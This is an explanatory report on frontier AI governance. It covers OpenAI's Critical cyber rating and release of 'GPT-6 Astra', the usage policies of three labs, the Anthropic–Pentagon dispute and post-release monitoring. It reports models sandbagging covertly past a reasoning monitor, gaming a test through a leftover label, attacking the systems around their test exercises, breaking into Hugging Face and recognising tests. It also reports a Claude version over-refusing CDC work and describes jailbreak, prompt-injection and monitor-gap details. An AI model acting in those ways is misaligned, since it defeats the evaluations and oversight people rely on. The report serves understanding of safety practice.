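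Once a developer publishes a model's weights, as Meta has done for many of its models, it cannot take them back. Under OpenAI's framework, if the company plans to publish a model's weights, its testers should therefore train the model further, as an attacker could, and see what it can do then.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first used its Critical threshold in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the threshold in cybersecurity. It isolated its testing environments more strictly, strengthened the encryption of Astra's weights, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused any Astra work that did not yet meet the new controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said OpenAI had informed the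 administration voluntarily. The government was still working out how it would review models before release.

OpenAI's safety framework wasn't ready either. In 2025 the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and announced in the same post that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

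#### The evidence of danger

The most direct evidence came from long tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Experts asked Astra to break into a browser and the core of an operating system, both widely used and well defended. They supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the test version lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. It broke into the operating system's core within 12 hours.

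Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a standard benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. This result was less informative because Astra may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built another test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

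Irregular, an outside security company, got less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in its main test, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited this as a reason to keep Astra at High. It chose the more serious rating instead, which is some evidence that it was not looking for the most convenient answer, although the rating delayed the release by weeks at most.

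OpenAI rated Astra High in biology and below High in self-improvement. On one biology test, which covered practical laboratory knowledge, whether Astra reached the 80% threshold depended on how refusals were scored. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct so that safety training doesn't hide what a model knows, and this raised the score to 90%.

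The definition of a Critical model dated from 2025, but three of the four tests OpenAI used to check whether Astra met it in biology were new. OpenAI had decided to retire two older tests. In one of them, some versions of the model had used a label left in the test software to work out how many correct answers to look for. OpenAI set preliminary pass marks for the new tests with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts, and wrote that setting them was difficult. Astra fell short on all four tests.

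All these tests also assume that the model is trying to do well. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases on one test and none on another. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did this covertly. OpenAI does not say that Astra underperformed on purpose in the tests behind its ratings, but a framework based on thresholds is unreliable if a model can choose to stay below them.

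#### The safeguards

OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards to protect against malicious users and harmful actions that nobody asked the model to take. To guard against malicious users, it trained Astra to refuse more reliably and set automatic filters to block dangerous answers. If an account looks risky, OpenAI can switch it to a stricter setting in which Astra refuses most security work that could be used for either attack or defence. To guard against unauthorised actions, OpenAI required Astra to pass new behavioural tests before staff could use it and added monitors that can interrupt an agent.

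In the best-known result, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had instructed other AI models to write requests that would get past the refusals of earlier GPT models. Sol was therefore likely to do badly, and OpenAI warns that Sol's score doesn't represent its performance in ordinary use. To check that Astra had not simply learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the requests from an attacking model that it had not used in Astra's training.

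In a test that OpenAI ran with its filters off, Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. This rate gives little indication of how often an attack would get past all of OpenAI's protections. It would be alarming if refusals were the only protection, because an attacker can keep trying.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would go beyond its instructions. It gave models extremely hard hacking exercises that they could shortcut by attacking the surrounding computer systems, as an earlier model had done in the Hugging Face incident. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's account of the limits of such tests, and noted that passing them without failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. One reason for caution is that Astra sometimes recognises that it is being tested.

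#### The release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but held back its most advanced hacking abilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version would help with defensive work such as checking code for flaws, but not with creating attacks. A small group of testers got broader access, which OpenAI planned to extend to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, part of its trusted access programme.

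In OpenAI's tests, Daybreak Blue raised the share of requests for code demonstrating that a flaw is exploitable that Astra completed from 2.4% to 92%. Defenders need such code to decide what to fix first. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of hacking requests, many of them outside the programme's purpose. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interfere with some legitimate work at first, and planned to relax them as they became more precise.

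### What "sufficiently minimize" means

The case for releasing Astra depends on OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what "sufficiently minimized" means in practice. The framework lists several kinds of relevant evidence. OpenAI might measure how much effort expert attackers need to find a jailbreak, how quickly it can fix a new one, or how many fake accounts a tester can open without detection. But the framework gives no figure for any of these measures and specifies no level of risk that would be too high.

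AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 version "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally doesn't say how confident it must be in its safeguards.

Finding a jailbreak would not be enough to prove that OpenAI had failed to sufficiently minimize the risk from Astra. OpenAI accepts that every model of this kind probably has some universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests, and aims only to make them slow and expensive to find. Its own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks, and it added protections against them before release. Four outside companies then looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

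A universal jailbreak that an amateur could find in an afternoon, and that left Astra's hacking ability intact, would be much stronger evidence. Even then, the person who found it could only report it. OpenAI has promised to review its safeguards if it sees reasonable evidence that they aren't working, but it would decide whether the evidence was reasonable and what to do about it. Employees can report suspected violations of the framework and request a summary of the test results, but only the board and the chief executive, or the person designated to decide, can change a decision to release.

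The public also sees only part of the argument. OpenAI keeps its full report on Astra's safeguards internal, partly because the details would help attackers. That is a fair reason, but OpenAI could make its standard easier to check without publishing those details. Before testing, it could announce that a skilled team must find no serious jailbreak in, say, 1,000 hours of work, and then publish the result. OpenAI already reports that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single AI chip. Outsiders can judge from that figure how hard OpenAI looked, but not how much searching without a serious find it would consider enough.

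### Companies as judges of their own models

The company deciding whether a model is safe has usually spent a great deal of money on it and wants to sell it. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes the final decision unless the board steps in. Drug companies, by contrast, cannot approve their own medicines.

The companies can reply that they no longer judge safety in private. Outside organisations test their models, the companies publish their reasoning in system cards that others can criticise, and the law now requires some of this work.

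Outside testing gave a less favourable picture of Astra's safety than OpenAI's own tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested whether Astra with safeguards would refuse dangerous requests in biology. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. In OpenAI's tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biological requests and 97% of those with both harmful and legitimate uses. The two organisations used different questions and scoring, so the results don't contradict each other.

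The testers worked under constraints, though. The UK's AI Security Institute examined whether people could monitor Astra's reasoning, which is harder to monitor than Sol's. It had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, the form in which the model can do the most damage. The four companies that looked for jailbreaks had better access than ordinary users, including information about which layer of protection had blocked them. Their long-standing relationships with OpenAI probably made them better at finding weaknesses, but a tester that depends on repeat business has a reason not to be too critical. None of these organisations could veto the release.

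System cards make criticism easier. Readers can question the 91.5% figure because OpenAI published how it chose the requests and disclosed that it had turned the filters off. But they have to trust that the results are correct. In September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly, a mistake no one could have found from the published card alone.

### What the law requires

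Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require leading AI companies to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act. The Preparedness Framework remains the company's own policy.

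The legal framework covers smaller disasters, including risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model, neither of which is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI is still working out how to assess manipulation and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

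Before releasing a model under this framework, OpenAI estimates how likely and how serious the possible harms are. For cyberattacks, it places the model in one of three tiers, the highest of which has the same definition as Critical. It then considers the safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. If the risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". The legal document therefore relies on the same undefined phrase as the voluntary one.

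It adds some useful duties. OpenAI must write down why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It must also document its assessment in a report on each model. In the EU, it must update that report if something seriously undermines the original reasoning, such as a serious incident or a change that makes the model more capable. For its most capable models, it considers at least every six months whether an update is due. OpenAI Ireland Limited is legally responsible for the company's compliance in the EU, and its board oversees the risks there. Consulting outside experts remains optional, since OpenAI says only that it "may" do so.

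OpenAI describes no step at which a regulator must approve a model before release. The laws mainly hold companies accountable afterwards. In California, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to follow its own published framework. In the EU, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties under the AI Act. A prosecutor could fairly easily show that OpenAI had skipped a report it promised to write, but would find it much harder to show that OpenAI was wrong to call a risk acceptable, because the company sets the standard. When the US government overrode a company's decision to release a model, Fable 5, in June, it used export controls and published no standard.

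## Usage policies: what customers may do with a model

When a company releases a model, it has to tell customers what they may do with it. It sets out these rules in a usage policy, which applies to both a student with a free account and an insurer processing a million claims. Most of the rules concern everyday harms rather than catastrophes.

### Rules for people and rules for models

A usage policy sets rules for a company's customers. The contract with an app builder makes the policy binding. A customer who signs up under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, for instance, also accepts its usage policies. OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a separate document, the Model Spec, and trains them to follow it. It reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes faithfulness to human intent as the foundation.

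Suppose a letting agency's software sends a model 200 rental applications and tells it to rank them and email a rejection to the bottom 150. The model may well do it, since the instruction is clear and doesn't sound dangerous. But OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions about housing without human review, and the company that makes the software has agreed to them by contract. If an employee checks each rejection before it goes out, the model's training, the policy and the contract all allow the request. If the emails go out automatically, the company has broken its contract, even though the model followed its customer's instructions.

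A model can also refuse more than its maker wants it to. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make Claude usable for the agency's work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

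### What the companies prohibit

OpenAI's current policy took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* dates from 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Google last changed its much shorter *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* in December 2024.

All three companies ban child sexual abuse material, terrorism, non-consensual intimate imagery, encouragement of self-harm, scams, malware, tracking people without their consent, and getting around safeguards. The law already forbids much of this, and terms of service are unlikely to deter a criminal. In practice, the bans are useful mainly because they let a company cut off a customer without having to prove a crime.

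The companies differ more on uses that are legal but contentious.

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning | Bans it, along with lobbying | Bans deception, such as false claims or messages that hide their source | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes |
| Sexual content involving adults | Bans sexual violence and non-consensual content | Bans all sexually explicit content | Bans pornography |
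| Police work | Requires OpenAI's approval | Bans making or suggesting decisions to investigate, arrest or charge someone | No specific rule |
| Conventional weapons | Bans developing, buying or using them | Bans developing them | No specific rule, but bans inciting or facilitating violence |

Using a model to write an honest campaign leaflet for a city council candidate appears to break OpenAI's rules but not Anthropic's or Google's. Google may also make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or where the public benefit greatly outweighs the harm.

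In law, medicine and finance, the companies mostly set conditions on use. OpenAI bars customers from offering tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic requires a qualified person with authority to change the model's recommendation to review it before anyone relies on it. The customer must also tell the person affected that AI helped produce the recommendation. In its previous update, effective September 2025, Anthropic described such requirements as applying to consumer-facing uses. They now apply to anyone who uses Claude for such a recommendation, including an employer that ranks job applicants using software the applicants never see.

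Suppose a health insurer wants a model to decide requests for hip replacements. Where the law permits, Anthropic lets the insurer approve a doctor-ordered operation without human review, but requires review before the insurer refuses one or approves only part of it. Google requires human supervision only for automated decisions that harm someone's rights. OpenAI's rule covers any automated step that materially affects a person's access to essential services, with no listed exception for favourable decisions. Anthropic's version seems better here because a quick approval does the patient no harm, and a reviewer who must confirm hundreds of approvals a day may pay less attention to the refusals.

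Anthropic also has rules for using Claude to control machines. If Claude controls a robot arm near people without someone approving each movement, a qualified person must be able to stop the arm at any time. The arm must also stop, or hold a safe position, if it loses its connection to Claude. The equipment itself, or a controller independent of the model, must limit the arm's speed and force.

OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) presents most of its changes as clarifications, including those on teenagers, high-stakes uses and training other models. OpenAI says that restricting the use of its models to train others is a safety measure, because the new model can gain abilities without gaining the safeguards. But the restriction applies only to models intended as alternatives to OpenAI's own, whereas a rule designed purely for safety would presumably cover any dangerous model.

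OpenAI also now requires prior approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, a partial return to an older practice. In 2021, OpenAI set requirements for apps case by case and did not allow tweet generators. In October 2022, it stopped requiring app builders to wait for approval, and the next month it stopped requiring them to register their apps. It said it would monitor for violations instead.

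### How duties change with the product

OpenAI's rule on licensed advice covers tools that advise others, so a person who asks ChatGPT about a rash does not break it. A startup selling a rash-diagnosis app built on the API needs to involve a licensed professional. ChatGPT can answer much the same question without one because the usage policy binds OpenAI's customers, not OpenAI itself.

App builders who use Claude must tell members of the public that they are dealing with AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface, but the builders don't have to name the model. Builders whose products serve children must follow further guidelines. Builders are also responsible for what their agents do through browsers and connected systems.

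Businesses have more room to negotiate. OpenAI can grant a partner an exception, only for a specific use, after considering the partner's identity, purpose and safeguards. Anthropic's policy mentions tailored restrictions only for certain government customers. Employers also have duties to their staff. If a chain of shops uses Claude to set shifts, a qualified person must review them, and the workers must know that AI was involved. OpenAI bans customers from using its models to infer employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

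The owner of a personal agent may never have read a usage policy, and the agent may work while the owner sleeps. OpenAI's rule on high-stakes steps covers transactions and submissions, so it seems to apply when one of its Dots files an insurance claim or applies for a job. The owner's confirmation would presumably count as human review. But OpenAI doesn't specify in the policy how careful the review must be, and people often approve forms they haven't read.

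Dots therefore depend more on built-in safeguards, such as the permissions and automatic review described earlier, than on their owners knowing the rules. Dots launched on a model called Astra, and OpenAI tests what Astra does with connected apps as well as what it writes in its final reply.

One danger is prompt injection, in which a stranger hides instructions for an agent in a web page or an email. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attack in 500 still succeeded, and an agent that manages someone's inbox reads text from strangers all day. It would be unreasonable to hold the agent's owner responsible for an action caused by a stranger's hidden instructions.

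### A companion app with teenage users

Suppose a company uses OpenAI's API to build an app for chatting with an AI companion. The company advertises the app to adults, but many of its users are fourteen.

OpenAI bans sexual or violent roleplay involving minors, and bans showing them age-inappropriate content. It also trains Astra not to engage in romantic roleplay with users it knows or predicts to be under 18, or to present itself as a substitute for real relationships. The usage policy doesn't list romantic roleplay, so the model's training is stricter than the published rule. But this training helps only if the model has some sign of the user's age. The app builder may have the user's date of birth when OpenAI has only the conversation. If the builder never asks for ages, or tells the model that every user is an adult, much of the protection may be lost.

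Anthropic avoids part of this problem by banning erotic chat for everyone. Its disclosure rule is less useful here, because a lonely teenager can know that the companion is software and still stop seeing friends. Neither company's usage policy bans companion apps for teenagers as such. OpenAI does train its models not to encourage dependence in users of any age, but dependence can develop over weeks without any single message that a filter would flag as harmful.

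### A security researcher

Anthropic allows people to look for flaws in systems that they own or have permission to test, including through bug bounty programmes. Claude's automatic filters may still misclassify this work as an attack and block it. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have broken the rules, and lets researchers apply for adjusted safeguards through a trusted access programme.

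The rules are harder on someone who wants to test the model itself. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic bans jailbreaking without its authorisation. One reason for these bans is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher after the fact. But the rules also let each company choose who may look for its mistakes, and an uninvited researcher who finds a serious jailbreak risks losing their account. The companies could solve much of this problem by promising not to punish anyone who reports a jailbreak privately and does no harm with it.

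### Anthropic and the Defense Department

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had relaxed its usual rules for this customer. By January 2026 its rules for the department allowed the use of Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

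In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

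Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, which would make "lawful" a weak safeguard. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

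Hegseth mainly argued that a supplier should have no veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also wrote that the company might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. He said its executives had suggested that the department call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two prohibitions. A commander would not want an operation to depend on a phone call to a software company. The term "mass surveillance" is also vague enough that the two sides could disagree in good faith about what it covers.

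The fear of sabotage found little support in court. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply chain risk, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The court held that the department could choose another supplier but that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it.

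A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result in a parallel case under another law, ruling two to one on 25 September that the department could exclude Claude from its supply chain. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the majority considered it the secretary's responsibility to balance the risks from new technology.

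On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

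Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two prohibitions. It could not see the department's prompts, so it might never have learned of a violation. Yet the department fought the clauses publicly, which is some evidence that contractual limits can matter even when a company can't monitor how its customer uses the model. But the department may have been objecting to the principle rather than to any limit on its plans.

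OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI's usage policy now requires national security customers to preserve human judgement over the use of force, and prohibits mass domestic surveillance. These rules restrict similar uses to the two rules that Anthropic refused to drop. But their effect depends on how OpenAI's contract defines the terms and who decides whether the Pentagon has complied, and the published policy doesn't address either.

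### Enforcement

When Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer, slow or limit their use, suspend them, or end their access. Google says in *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, that it uses automated systems and human reviewers to find violations, and notifies users when it confirms one. If a person repeatedly violates the policy, Google can restrict their use of its AI products or their whole Google account, which may also hold their email and photographs. OpenAI can remove access or impose other penalties, and can withhold access whenever it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect someone.

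OpenAI and Google allow appeals, but each company hears appeals against its own penalties. Anthropic's usage policy lists penalties but no appeal procedure. A mistaken penalty can be especially harmful when the customer is an app builder. If an AI company suspends a tutoring app because a few users abused it, thousands of other pupils may lose their tutor.

The companies' usage policies and Google's help page give no figures for warnings, suspensions or successful appeals. A count of suspended accounts alone would not show how well a company enforces its rules, because it could rise because of more abuse, better detection or more mistakes. To judge enforcement, one would also need to estimate how many violations the company missed and know how often it reversed its decisions on appeal.

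### Do usage policies just shift liability?

A cynic might say that usage policies exist mainly to let AI companies blame their customers, and the contracts offer some support for this view. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, people who build and share a customised version of ChatGPT are "solely responsible", as between them and OpenAI, for output based on their configuration. Anthropic makes the qualified reviewer responsible for the accuracy of high-risk advice, even though Anthropic trained the model that may have made the error. The policies also create work for customers. After OpenAI's October 2025 update, the law firm Baker Donelson advised organisations to review how they govern AI and to avoid marketing AI tools as regulated professional guidance.

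But it often makes sense to give customers these duties. A hospital knows which of its staff are qualified to check a diagnosis, and an AI company usually doesn't. The duties can also protect people who aren't party to the contract, such as a tenant whose rejection a human has to read or a worker next to a robot arm. Anthropic risked an agreement worth up to $200 million to keep two prohibitions. If it had cared only about liability, it could have accepted "all lawful uses" and made the department responsible for the consequences.

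It is hard to check whether customers follow a rule requiring human review. Through the API, OpenAI can see a request to assess a loan application and the model's answer, but it can't see whether a loan officer read the answer before the bank refused the loan. A bank that skips the review may send the same requests as one that does it, so automatic monitoring can't confirm that a review took place, though it can catch someone trying to write malware. An AI company would have to audit its high-risk customers, or at least ask them for records, to avoid relying on them to comply voluntarily.

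## Monitoring after release

Companies monitor AI models after release because tests and rules leave gaps. Someone may find a new jailbreak in the first week, and a customer may ignore the usage policy they accepted. OpenAI can check requests, answers and, when the model works as an agent, the commands it runs, but it can't see whether a loan officer read an answer before the bank acted on it.

A company looking for misuse has to work out what the user is trying to do. If it is also looking for misalignment, it has to compare what the user asked for with what the model did. An agent that copies a customer database to an outside server runs the same command whether the user is a thief, someone who wanted a backup, or an honest employee who never asked for the copy.

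OpenAI treats monitoring for misalignment as a backstop that cannot replace good training, and it hopes to train future models so well that they never set off the monitors.

### From classifiers to human investigators

Companies start with classifiers, which need little enough computing power to run on everything. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI said it compared every image users uploaded with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. Fingerprints can't identify new images, so OpenAI also ran a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, on all uploaded and generated images.

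For text, Anthropic runs classifiers on what users write and on Claude's responses, either before or after delivery. Only a check before delivery can keep a harmful answer from the user, but it delays responses for all users, which a later check does not.

Other classifiers use the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing each word. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) compares two common kinds of monitor. One is a second language model that is given written instructions about what to look for and answers in words. The other is a probe, which multiplies each of the monitored model's internal numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A probe takes little extra computation because the monitored model has already computed the numbers.

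The paper recommends combining a prompt with a probe when computing power is plentiful, because the combination needs less training data and works well on unfamiliar cases. When computing power is limited, it recommends first using a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the model's internal numbers as features, only a few of which are active at once. Monitoring internal activity may become more important as models' written reasoning gets harder to monitor, a trend that *Astra is hard to monitor* discusses.

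*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system for monitoring how OpenAI's staff and researchers use models. The automated layers are probes, a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it, and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. The later layers can examine a whole session, including the agent's actions and any available reasoning, for signs of data theft, destructive behaviour or unauthorised access.

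Whether an agent's action is appropriate can depend on what happened earlier in the session. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and 40 minutes later it deletes some old logs. The deletion is routine unless the user wrote at the start that the auditors need those logs. A classifier that sees only the delete command cannot distinguish the two cases.

Other patterns appear only across several sessions. OpenAI has given its monitors more context for accounts it considers high-risk so they can catch this kind of abuse. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) adds that the company compares suspicious activity with outside intelligence about known attackers, partly to identify hijacked accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other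 organisations. Permanently banning the company that owned the key would have punished a victim.

Human investigators then work out what happened. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's team gets leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources, and tries to identify the people responsible where the evidence allows. An investigation can grow well beyond the first lead. The one described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with AI-generated social media posts, which investigators traced to a supposed expert community in Israel. Its website carried copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia.

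OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing a concern about misalignment in its own research. The most serious alerts go straight to the safety, security and research teams. If these teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. This is a good rule because the work pauses by default when a case is unclear.

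The response to misuse depends on its severity. OpenAI can block more of a user's requests, lower their usage limits, make them log in again, move them to a lower tier of access or remove them. It reports confirmed child abuse material to the authorities. When the fault lies in the model, a company can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. OpenAI also took down a well-liked internal system for further testing, although this slowed its work, according to an employee quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*.

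### Why one detector is not enough

When harmful conversations are rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose that 30 out of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and that a detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 30 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so roughly 97% of the flagged conversations would be harmless.

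Now add a second check that passes on 99% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 30 | 999,970 |
| After the first detector | about 30 | about 1,000 |
| After the second check | about 29 | about 10 |

About three in four of the remaining alarms are real. A company that banned users based on the first detector alone would punish about 1,000 innocent people to stop 30 harmful conversations. The second check leaves investigators with about 39 conversations, few enough to review carefully.

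OpenAI said in April 2026 that more than 900 million people used its AI each week. If each person had one conversation a week, the first detector would raise over 900,000 alarms, and about 35,000 would remain after the second check. That is still a lot for people to read, which helps explain why a company might want more than two automated layers.

The second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. ChatGPT users send over 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam, and many presumably paste in the suspicious message. A detector that reacts to fraudulent wording would flag those users even though they are trying to avoid fraud. A second check that reacts to the same wording would repeat the mistake, but one that also reads the user's question could correct it.

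A later check also can't recover a conversation that the first detector missed, so a company may want the first detector to flag more conversations, even if more of them are harmless. If it flagged 1% of harmless conversations instead of 0.1%, the second check would receive about 10,000 false alarms and would leave about 100 for human investigators. The extra work might be worthwhile to catch more of the harmful conversations.

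### What monitoring costs

Checking in stages also saves computing power. If the second check needs 1,000 times as much computing power per conversation as the first, running it on all million conversations would use about 500 times as much as running the first check on every conversation and the second only on those the first flags.

Monitoring can still take a lot of compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, or about one extra chip for every five running the monitored models. The overhead varied substantially between kinds of work. Probes use little compute, so most of the overhead probably comes from models that read long records of what other models did.

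The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the 20% estimate reflects internal research and that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total computing it monitors. The estimate therefore gives little idea of how much compute is needed to monitor an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, which may be much less.

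Even an accurate detector can't catch problems in activity that a company doesn't monitor. Before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left out some training and other runs in which models used tools. It later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If that is right, OpenAI already had adequate safeguards but wasn't using them where they were needed. But it ran those tests knowing what had gone wrong, and a known failure is easier to catch than an unexpected one.

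### When a monitor stops a task

OpenAI's misalignment monitor can interrupt Astra during a task. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may then ask the user to review the action before the model continues. In the API, where OpenAI has no user to ask, the task stops.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for app builders, explains that when a conversation is stopped, their software should take no further actions for it, keep the relevant records, and show the person responsible what happened so that they can check for changes the agent has already made. The software should not retry automatically, and the API offers no general way to resume the conversation.

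Suppose a bookkeeping app uses Astra to pay 40 invoices, and the monitor stops the task after the twelfth. Stopping the task doesn't reverse any payments, so someone has to find out which suppliers have been paid. If the app restarted the task from the beginning, it might pay 12 invoices twice. The payment that triggered the stop may also have gone through, because the monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each action in advance.

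A false alarm can disrupt an app builder's work more than a ChatGPT user's. OpenAI warns that its checks may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user at the keyboard can review the action and continue, but an app that prepares accounts overnight may not have them ready by morning.

Businesses can also have alerts from the API, Codex and ChatGPT sent to their own systems, according to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution*. This lets a security team learn about a problem that an employee approved without much thought. The alerts only provide information, and OpenAI tells app builders that setting them up for the API does not turn on automatic stopping.

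### What companies cannot see

When an API customer has Zero Data Retention, a classifier could still check a request as it passes through, but an investigator would have no record to review a month later.

Old records can be very important when investigating misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, probably to help train other models. Investigators dated the earliest activity they saw to the first week of July, which they could hardly have done without some record from that time.

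OpenAI can vet customers before it approves Zero Data Retention. But a respectable company can still employ a dishonest person or have its API key stolen, and without records, the abuse would be harder to reconstruct. There is still good reason to offer the arrangement, because a hospital or law firm may be unable to use a service that stores confidential information.

OpenAI's promise not to train on business data by default does not by itself prevent the company from checking that data for abuse. A developer may see nothing when a customer runs the model on the customer's own closed network, as Anthropic found with the Defense Department. The same is true when people run open-weight models on their own computers. The developer may hear about misuse only if a victim, a journalist or the police discover it.

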